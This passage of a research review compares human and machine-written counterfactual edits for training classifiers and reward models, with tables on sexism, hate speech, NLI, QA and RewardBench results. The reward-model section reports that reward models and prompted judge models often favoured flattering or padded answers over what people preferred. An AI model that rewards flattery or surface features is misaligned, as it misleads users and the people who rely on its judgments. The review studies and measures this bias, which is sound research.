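| Polyjuice | 1.7 / 1.7 | 0.90 / 0.89 | About 79% / 84%, with Flan-T5 |

Two of the researchers measured the failure rates by hand, labelling 100 edits per program for each task without seeing the originals. The researchers report ChatGPT's rates separately, and the combined rates for the other two programs can be calculated from the totals.

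People changed about as many tokens in sexist texts as Flan-T5 did, but they were better at choosing which words to change. Flan-T5 and Polyjuice usually left the sexism in place. For example, Flan-T5 changed "more" to "less" in "Men are more willing to take risks than women", which reverses the claim but is still a stereotype.

The comparison also favours people, because the collectors of the human edits had already discarded the failures. Sen and colleagues deliberately left the machine edits unchecked to see what full automation would achieve. This puts Polyjuice at a particular disadvantage, since Wu and colleagues intended people to label its output. The lack of checking may also explain why ChatGPT trailed people by more on hate speech, where its edits failed three times as often as on sexism. The study didn't test training on only the successful ChatGPT edits, which would be a fairer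 test of ChatGPT as an editor.

### What the difficulty scores add

To find out what makes an edit useful, Sen and colleagues measured how easily RoBERTa could learn each one. Their measure, pointwise V-information (PVI), compares the probabilities that two models give to the assigned label y. One model sees the text x and the other sees no text:

PVI = log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y | no text).

With two equally common labels, the score is 1 when the text makes the model certain of the assigned label, 0 when the text doesn't help, and negative when the text points to the other label. Flan-T5's sentence about risk-taking scored −1.91, which means the model gave the assigned label, "non-sexist", a probability of about 13%.

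Edits with very low scores are often mislabeled. Four of the five lowest-scoring hate-speech edits were polite refusals by ChatGPT to write hateful text. A filter had failed to remove them, so they entered the training data labeled as hate.

The researchers then used regression to relate the scores to properties of the edits. Positive numbers mean the edits are easier to learn, and those in the rows for the three programs are relative to human edits.

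| Property of the edit | Sexism | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Polyjuice | −0.295 | −0.127 |
| Written by Flan-T5 | −0.287 | −0.102 |
| Written by ChatGPT | +0.018 (not significant) | +0.060 |
| Removes a gender word | +0.139 | – |
| Adds a gender word | −0.248 | – |
| Adds an identity term to make a text hateful | – | +0.099 |

Edits closer in meaning to their originals were also harder to learn. The regression coefficients are probably not in PVI units, because the intercept for hate speech is 1.74, well above the highest score any edit could receive. Their signs and relative sizes are still informative.

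Label errors probably explain much of this pattern too. A program that swaps one gender word for another leaves a sexist sentence sexist, so a model has trouble learning to label the edited sentence "non-sexist". A regression on only the correctly labelled edits would give better evidence about the other properties.

ChatGPT's hate-speech edits were easier to learn than human ones but less useful for training. Sen and colleagues suggest that the best edits are neither too hard nor too easy, but repetition may be a simpler explanation. The five easiest hate-speech edits all came from ChatGPT and all contain the word "filthy", including one that insults a virus rather than a group of people. Although ChatGPT changed more words than any other editor, its edits could still be repetitive, and a classifier can learn to recognize "filthy" without learning much about hate speech.

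### Larger edits and borrowed ideas

Two systems that generate sentiment edits allowed a more direct test of whether human edits are too small and too alike. *NeuroCounterfactuals* takes the nouns from a sentence and has GPT-2, tuned on text of the opposite sentiment, write a new sentence containing them. For example, "The motorcycle is the worst part in the game" becomes "The motorcycle is the best part of the film, and it's a game changer". *CORE* searches millions of review sentences for ones that could suggest an edit, then gives GPT-3 words from those sentences and instructions based on the ones the original crowdworkers received.

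Both studies include human edits as a baseline and use equal numbers of edits from each source. The results in the rows without edits come from smaller training sets.

| Study | Edits added | Tweets | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon | Expert contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NeuroCounterfactuals* | None | 77.9 | 90.3 | 94.7 | 90.4 | 86.9 |
| | Human | 80.3 | 91.0 | 94.5 | 91.9 | 92.8 |
| | The system's own, closer version | 78.7 | 92.0 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 90.0 |
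| | Yang and colleagues | 77.0 | 89.7 | 93.2 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| *CORE* | None | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 | – | 81.4 |
| | Human | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | – | 86.7 |
| | GPT-3 without the search | 75.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 | – | 83.4 |
| | GPT-3 with the search | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 | – | 84.6 |

In the first study, human edits beat Yang and colleagues' automatic edits on every test, the reverse of the 2021 result. The setup may have hurt the automatic edits, because the experimenters split reviews into sentences, and a sentence the program hadn't changed could still get the review's new label. But the same problem could affect the human edits.

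Models trained on human edits score 1.6 points higher on tweets than models trained on the larger edits in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, the same on Amazon and slightly lower on Yelp. They also score a point lower on SST-2, but that result is less reliable because the experimenters had tuned GPT-2 on SST-2, including its test sentences.

The larger edits were not more diverse either. Distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences that are distinct, is 0.49 for human edits, 0.45 for the closer version of the machine edits, and 0.38 for a looser version that keeps only the first word of the original as its starting point. When the experimenters compared more and less similar edits from the system's output, the more similar ones did better on tweets and Amazon by about half a point or more. Without the required nouns, the system produced almost unrelated sentences, and accuracy fell on every test except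 IMDb. These results suggest that some resemblance to the original helps, and they give little support to the idea that larger edits supply missing variety.

*CORE* provides better evidence that variety helps. With the search, GPT-3's edits beat human ones on all three outside sources, by 0.7 to 2.6 points. Without it, GPT-3's edits did about as well as human ones on tweets and SST-2, so borrowed wording accounts for most of the lead there. The search didn't help on Yelp, even though the collection it searched included Yelp reviews. The method still relied on human work, because the experimenters trained the search system on the 1,700 human edits.

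In both studies, classifiers trained on human edits still do better on the expert contrast sets than those trained on machine-written edits. A classifier that has to notice a small, decisive change seems to benefit most from training on small changes, even when different people wrote the training and test edits.

### How much a wrong label matters

*CORE* succeeded even though its film-review edits had the wrong label about as often as ChatGPT's hate-speech edits, because its edits were a small addition to IMDb's full training set. The table shows each failure rate multiplied by the edits' share of the training data.

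| Machine edits | Failed edits | Edits in training set | Failed edits in training set | Result against human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CORE*, sentiment | 41% | 6% | 3% | Ahead |
| ChatGPT, sexism | 14% | 25% | 4% | Slightly behind |
| *NeuroCounterfactuals*, closer version | 54% | 21% | 11% | Mixed |
| Yang and colleagues, retested | 76% | 21% | 16% | Behind |
| Flan-T5 and Polyjuice, sexism | 79% | 25% | 20% | Behind |
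| ChatGPT, hate speech | 42% | 50% | 21% | Behind |
| Flan-T5 and Polyjuice, hate speech | 84% | 50% | 42% | Behind |

Machine edits perform worse relative to human edits when more of the edits in the training set are failures. The rows cover different tasks and models, and two of the failure rates come from samples of 50 and include ungrammatical sentences. Even so, we would expect this order if label errors caused most of the advantage of human edits.

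Inference labels are harder for both machines and people to get right. *CORE* found that 40% of its MNLI edits were mislabelled, whereas new readers in *DISCO* disagreed with about 17% of human-edited SNLI labels. *CORE* and *CREST* also avoid neutral pairs, whose meaning is too subtle, so their machine editors do only part of the crowdworkers' job.

### Whether people or instructions make edits narrow

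The MNLI experiment in *CORE* has no human-edited baseline, but it helps show where narrow edits come from, because *CORE* sorts machine edits into the same Polyjuice types that Joshi and He used for human ones. Negations made up 24% of the classified edits when GPT-3 worked from instructions alone and 15% when it also had retrieved words, compared with about 3% for the human-edited SNLI pairs. The tasks differ, since GPT-3 only switched between entailment and contradiction, which invites negation. Still, given much the same request, GPT-3 used negation, the most obvious edit, at least as readily as people did.

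This habit may have affected training. On HANS, a test built from sentence pairs with high word overlap, accuracy was 68.2% after training without edits, 64.4% with edits GPT-3 made unaided, and 72.6% with edits it made using retrieved words. When the words were retrieved by ordinary keyword similarity, accuracy fell to 60.5%, so retrieved words help only if they suggest a suitable change.

In the harmful-language edits, ChatGPT, like the crowdworkers, mostly made sexist texts harmless by removing gender words. The hate-speech annotators, whose instructions put variety ahead of small changes, produced a wider mix of edits. This also suggests that asking for the smallest change pushes any editor towards the same few solutions, but the repeated "filthy" shows that a model also has tendencies that the instructions don't explain. *AutoCAD* (2022) includes machine-written contradictions that avoid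 negation, such as "young" against "old", but a few selected examples can't show how often this happens.

### Question answering

In *CATFOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) make the strongest claim for diversity. They retrieved new passages for questions in SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are phrases from the passage, and had language models write a related question and answer for each new passage. They compared the results with those of RGF, an older machine method, and included no human edits.

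The researchers checked the answers with automatic filters, including one based on agreement among three question-answering models. They inspected 50 examples from each of four generators by hand. Fewer than 5% of the answers were wrong for the two best generators, compared with about 20% for RGF.

Adding the new questions raised RoBERTa's average exact-match score on six outside datasets by 1.9 to 4.2 points, compared with 2.9 for RGF. Sachdeva and colleagues report that more diverse questions brought larger gains, but across the seven generators, including RGF, their four diversity measures correlate with the average gain at only about 0.2 to 0.5. Questions from Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2 were almost equally diverse, but one set raised the score by 3.0 points and the other by 4.1.

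These questions are also far from minimal edits, since they come with new passages and often ask about something else. The gains show that machine-written questions can help, but without a baseline of equally many ordinary questions, we can't tell whether the link to an original question matters.

### Comparisons since 2025

Much recent work no longer uses human editors. *Macro* (2026) uses only machine-written edits, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) has a language model write counterfactuals for natural language inference. *SALAD* (2025) compares human and machine edits directly. Under ordinary training, human edits lowered accuracy on hard MNLI pairs less than a GPT model's edits did.

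The GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models in the earlier comparisons are now several generations old. Wang and Song's 2026 results on HateCheck suggest that current models could recognise most edits that leave a post hateful, then discard or rewrite them. This would remove much of the label error that weakened ChatGPT's edits in 2023, but it wouldn't by itself stop a model from using the same word every time.

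## Whether the benefit survives in larger pretrained models

In natural language inference, better pretrained models have gained less from human edits than weaker ones, and RoBERTa has gained nothing. Nobody appears to have run the same equal-size comparison on a large generative model. Researchers have recently trained models with billions of parameters on counterfactual pairs, but mostly on machine-written ones.

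### The same edits with different models

Joshi and He trained BERT and RoBERTa on either the edited sentence pairs or an equal number of unedited SNLI pairs, then tested them on MNLI. *PairCFR* made the same comparison with T5 and three models from the BERT family. The table lists the results for the BERT family, ordered by each model's accuracy after training on unedited data. The *PairCFR* figures average the two halves of MNLI.

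| Study | Model | Unedited | CAD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PairCFR* | Sentence-BERT | 54.9 | 57.3 | +2.4 |
| *PairCFR* | BERT | 58.4 | 59.7 | +1.3 |
| Joshi and He | BERT | 59.7 | 60.2 | +0.5 |
| *PairCFR* | RoBERTa | 70.8 | 70.6 | −0.2 |
| Joshi and He | RoBERTa | 73.8 | 70.0 | −3.8 |

CAD's advantage shrinks with every row. Part of this decline is automatic, because a baseline that scores high by chance also reduces CAD's measured advantage. This may explain the difference between the two RoBERTa rows, whose CAD scores are within a point of each other but whose baselines are three points apart. But the advantage also shrinks across the three *PairCFR* models, where each score is an average of seven runs. BERT's half-point gain in Joshi and He's test is only about one standard error, so it is effectively a tie.

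Two or three models are too few to establish a scaling law. BERT and RoBERTa have nearly the same design and differ mainly in pretraining, for which RoBERTa had about ten times as much text. The table therefore provides evidence about the effect of better pretraining, but little about the effect of size. None of these experiments changes the number of parameters while keeping everything else fixed.

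The pattern doesn't hold for every task either. It holds for film reviews, where edits lowered BERT's accuracy less than that of simpler classifiers. In sexism detection, however, CAD raised BERT's out-of-domain score by ten points and logistic regression's by only five. Training on VitaminC instead of FEVER improved performance on adversarial inference for the larger ALBERT model but not for BERT.

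Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CoBA*, report gains that don't shrink with newer models. Adding human edits to the original training data raised accuracy on IMDb by 1.7 points for BERT, 2.2 for DeBERTaV3, 2.8 for T5 and 3.1 for ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT. On SNLI the gains were 1.8, 3.3, 4.5 and 2.9 points, in the same order. Because the edits were added to the original data and the tests were in-domain, these results can't show whether edits beat fresh examples or help on new sources.

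The gain of 4.5 points is also suspiciously large, since the edited pairs would add only about 1% to SNLI's full training set. In the same paper, BERT without augmentation labels 52.3% of the human-edited reviews correctly, whereas Kaushik and colleagues got 88.3% from BERT after training it on 19,000 reviews. A weak baseline could explain both results.

### Learning from rare examples

Joshi and He explain their RoBERTa result with an idea from Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. Tu and colleagues found that pretrained models do better on tests like HANS, where high word overlap often doesn't mean entailment, because they learn from the few training examples that break the usual pattern. Only 727 of MNLI's 393,000 training pairs have a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise but which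 the premise doesn't entail.

To test this, they removed the non-entailment pairs with the highest overlap. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models did little better than guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. Pretraining had made the models better at learning the exception from a few cases, but had not taught it to them in advance.

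Applied to CAD, the argument is that a sample of 8,300 unedited pairs contains many different reasons for a contradiction, some only a few times. A weaker model may miss the rare ones and benefit when an editor isolates one of them. RoBERTa can learn more of them from the unedited pairs, so it would lose more when rewrites of the same seeds replace four-fifths of those pairs. This would explain why CAD does worse than unedited data with RoBERTa, instead of equally well.

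The explanation is plausible, but Joshi and He didn't test it, and one of their results fits it poorly. At MNLI's rate, a sample of 8,300 pairs would contain about 15 high-overlap exceptions. Their models still scored below 10% on the HANS pairs without entailment after either kind of training, so that few examples were evidently not enough to learn this pattern. Reasons such as a changed number or verb may be common enough for RoBERTa to learn, but Joshi and He didn't count how often each occurs in unedited data.

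Tu and colleagues also found a kind of error that better pretraining hardly reduced. PAWS is a set of question pairs that contain the same words but often differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. The table gives accuracy on HANS after training on MNLI, and on PAWS after training on question pairs from Quora.

| Model | HANS | PAWS |
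|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.1 | 39.5 |

When the researchers trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but rose slowly to around 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences are longer and grammatically more complex. They also resemble human edits more closely than HANS sentences do, because a small change in a natural sentence reverses the answer. If edits still help strong models, they may help most with distinctions like these, which a few ordinary examples don't teach.

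Training time also complicates the comparison, because stopping early may understate how much a model can learn from unedited data. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. This fits the suggestion that longer training strengthened the film-review baseline in *PairCFR*.

### Whether prompted models still fail on edited text

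A low score on edited text is evidence about whether a generative model still makes the errors that edits expose, but not about whether training on edited data would correct them or whether human editing would be worth the cost.

*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a set of tests based on the EU's AI Act, includes the expert contrast sets for IMDb and BoolQ. GPT-4 Turbo was correct on 98.5% of the edited reviews and 86.7% of the edited questions. Llama 3-70B was correct on 54% and 80%, and Mistral-7B on 12% and 28.3%.

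The low scores probably don't measure comprehension. In the BoolQ prompt, the model sees the original question and its correct answer, followed by the edited question, whose answer is always the opposite. A model would therefore score zero by always repeating the answer it has just seen and 100% by always reversing it. The review test has a similar format. Mistral scored 12%, far worse than guessing, which suggests that it often copied the earlier label.

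The test is also small. Every BoolQ score is a multiple of one-sixtieth, so the test probably used 60 questions, and the standard error for a model scoring near 80% would be about five points. The results also can't be used to measure how often a model gets both members of a pair right, because the prompt reveals one of the answers.

In 2026, Aarnes and Setty scored whole pairs on VitaminC, where their untuned 8-billion-parameter model failed on about one pair in six, partly because some of its answers were unreadable. This result and the HateCheck results from the same year suggest that recent models still make such errors, though much less often than the early classifiers did. No published 2025 or 2026 study appears to report pair scores for leading prompted models on the original edited reviews, the edited SNLI pairs or the expert contrast sets.

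Even if someone ran that test now, a high score would be ambiguous. The edited reviews and sentence pairs have been public since 2019 and the contrast sets since 2020, so a model's pretraining text may include them and their labels. Scoring by pairs doesn't solve this, since copies of the files would normally contain both members of each pair.

Pair scoring does help with a different kind of contamination, in which a model has memorised the original reviews but not the edits. Such a model will do well on the originals and fail on their edited versions. A low pair score is therefore evidence of a fault, but a high one could reflect either understanding or memorisation. Testing the model on newly edited reviews would show which. At the seven minutes per review that Gardner and colleagues' experts needed, editing 200 new reviews would take about 23 hours.

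New readers disputed about one in six labels in the SNLI edits, so scores above the low eighties on this set may reflect its annotators' habits more than skill at inference.

### Whether training on edits would correct the errors

No published study appears to have compared a current leading model fine-tuned on human edits with the same model fine-tuned on equally many unedited examples. There also seems to be no such comparison using the edited reviews or SNLI pairs for generative models with only a few billion parameters.

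The closest study is again Aarnes and Setty's, which improved the 8-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on VitaminC's human-revised evidence. But most of the gain came from more readable answers, the tests came from the same dataset as the training examples, and the study didn't compare the results with training on an equal amount of unrevised evidence.

*Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024) found that large models fine-tuned on ordinary classification data generalised well to new domains, so edits may have less error to correct in these models. Edited and unedited data still need to be compared directly, which would cost little because the edited data already exist. Training an 8-billion-parameter model once on the 8,300 CAD pairs and once on 8,300 unedited SNLI pairs, then testing both versions on MNLI and on newly written edits, would be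 far more informative than another test with RoBERTa.

Researchers have instead tended to use strong models as editors and train small ones on the results. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, gpt-5-mini edited SNLI premises, and a panel of language models had to approve each edit unanimously. The researchers then trained ELECTRA-Small on these pairs, mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs redrawn in every pass. The share of pairs for which the model got both answers right rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. The same process produced the training and test edits, so the improvement may partly reflect learning the patterns in gpt-5-mini's edits. The result also doesn't show whether gpt-5-mini itself would benefit from such training.

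### Reward models trained on edited answers

A reward model is a language model that developers train to score answers, usually to improve another model with the scores. It learns from pairs of answers with the better one marked. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability that the first answer is better is σ(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If the preferred answers tend to be longer, the model may learn to reward length, much as a review classifier learns to use "horror".

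Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, applied counterfactual augmentation to this problem in a system named Crome. Gemini 2.0 Flash first identifies the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of those qualities, changing as little else as possible. The original and rewritten answers form a training pair in which the better answer is known.

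The system also makes neutral pairs by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question and labelling them a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so differences in length or polish shouldn't affect the scores. A final filter keeps the pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or with little confidence. Training then minimises

L = −Σ log σ(s_better − s_worse) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

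where d is the difference between the scores of two tied answers. The second sum covers the neutral pairs, and its penalty is smallest when d is 0. (The formula in the paper has an extra minus sign before this term, which would encourage large differences, but the accompanying text describes the version above.)

The edits with a known winner work much like CAD, since they change a causal feature and leave the rest unchanged. Different edits also change different qualities, which should reduce the harm from partial editing. In the paper's theoretical analysis, error grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features, but this result assumes perfect edits that change one quality at a time.

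Each cell below gives average accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the better of two answers. The first figure is for models that compare both answers directly, and the second is for Bradley–Terry models. RRM is an earlier augmentation method that also adds artificial comparisons.

| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2 billion parameters | 53.8 / 65.5 | 66.2 / 67.0 | 70.7 / 72.5 |
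| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 78.2 / 72.7 | 82.0 / 78.2 | 83.2 / 80.8 |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion | 81.2 / 79.1 | 82.5 / 83.5 | 87.8 / 85.5 |

Within the Gemma family, Crome's gain over ordinary training hardly shrinks with model size under Bradley–Terry scoring, from 6.9 points for the small model to 6.3 for the large one. Under direct comparison, the gain falls from 16.9 points to 6.6, but the small model's baseline was barely above guessing. So counterfactual augmentation can still help at 9 billion parameters, at least for this task and with edits of this kind.

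Most of Crome's advantage over RRM comes from questions about safety and reasoning. On difficult chat questions, Crome did worse than RRM in three of the six comparisons, by up to 3.3 points. It was more robust when Srivastava and colleagues paraphrased the text or inserted irrelevant material, and with the largest model in its direct-comparison form, it beat RRM on 21 of 23 such changes. Models trained without the neutral pairs did worse than those trained with any of the neutral types, so quality edits alone don't explain the result. In the comparison with ordinary training, the edits were added to the original data, and no humans wrote any of them.

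In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) edited spurious features directly. A language model rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, then rewrote the results to remove the added feature. Both texts in each pair were therefore machine rewrites, which makes it harder for a reward model to succeed by detecting which text was edited, as BERT often could with the human-edited reviews.

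People then judged 100 pairs for each feature. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar faults when prompted to judge answers. They preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. These models are no longer the latest, but the result shows that strong general models can still rely on surface features when judging quality.

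Fine-tuning on pairs that marked the exaggerated answer as worse lowered disagreement to 32.5% of pairs. It also cut the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated answer from 20.5 points to 10.0, with little change on RewardBench.

The one-sided labels may be part of the reason. The reward models' preference for lists mostly matched people's, so marking every added list as a fault could teach a model to reject answers that people like. Bharadwaj and colleagues had people judge answers but not write the edits.

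### Whether people should still write the edits

The better a model is, the more human edits it takes to find one that exposes an error. BERT mislabelled 15.8% of the expert edits of film reviews. At the $0.65 that Kaushik and colleagues paid per edit, finding each error would cost about $4. At GPT-4 Turbo's error rate of 1.5%, it would cost about $43, without accounting for any help the model got from the prompt. Edits that a model already labels correctly can still be useful in training, but probably less so.

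It would usually be cheaper to have a machine write many candidate edits, keep those the model is uncertain about, and pay people only to label them. But such edits fit one model's weaknesses. When Jin and colleagues compared four models trained on IMDb, only about 7% to 9% of the most important words were important to all four. A set chosen to challenge one model may therefore be less useful for its successor, whereas edits that people write without reference to a model don't have this problem.

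Human labels are harder to replace than human writing. If a leading model misjudges an edit, training on its label will pass on the mistake, and a panel of similar models may assign the same wrong label. Human labels are most useful on those examples, provided that people can agree on the answer.
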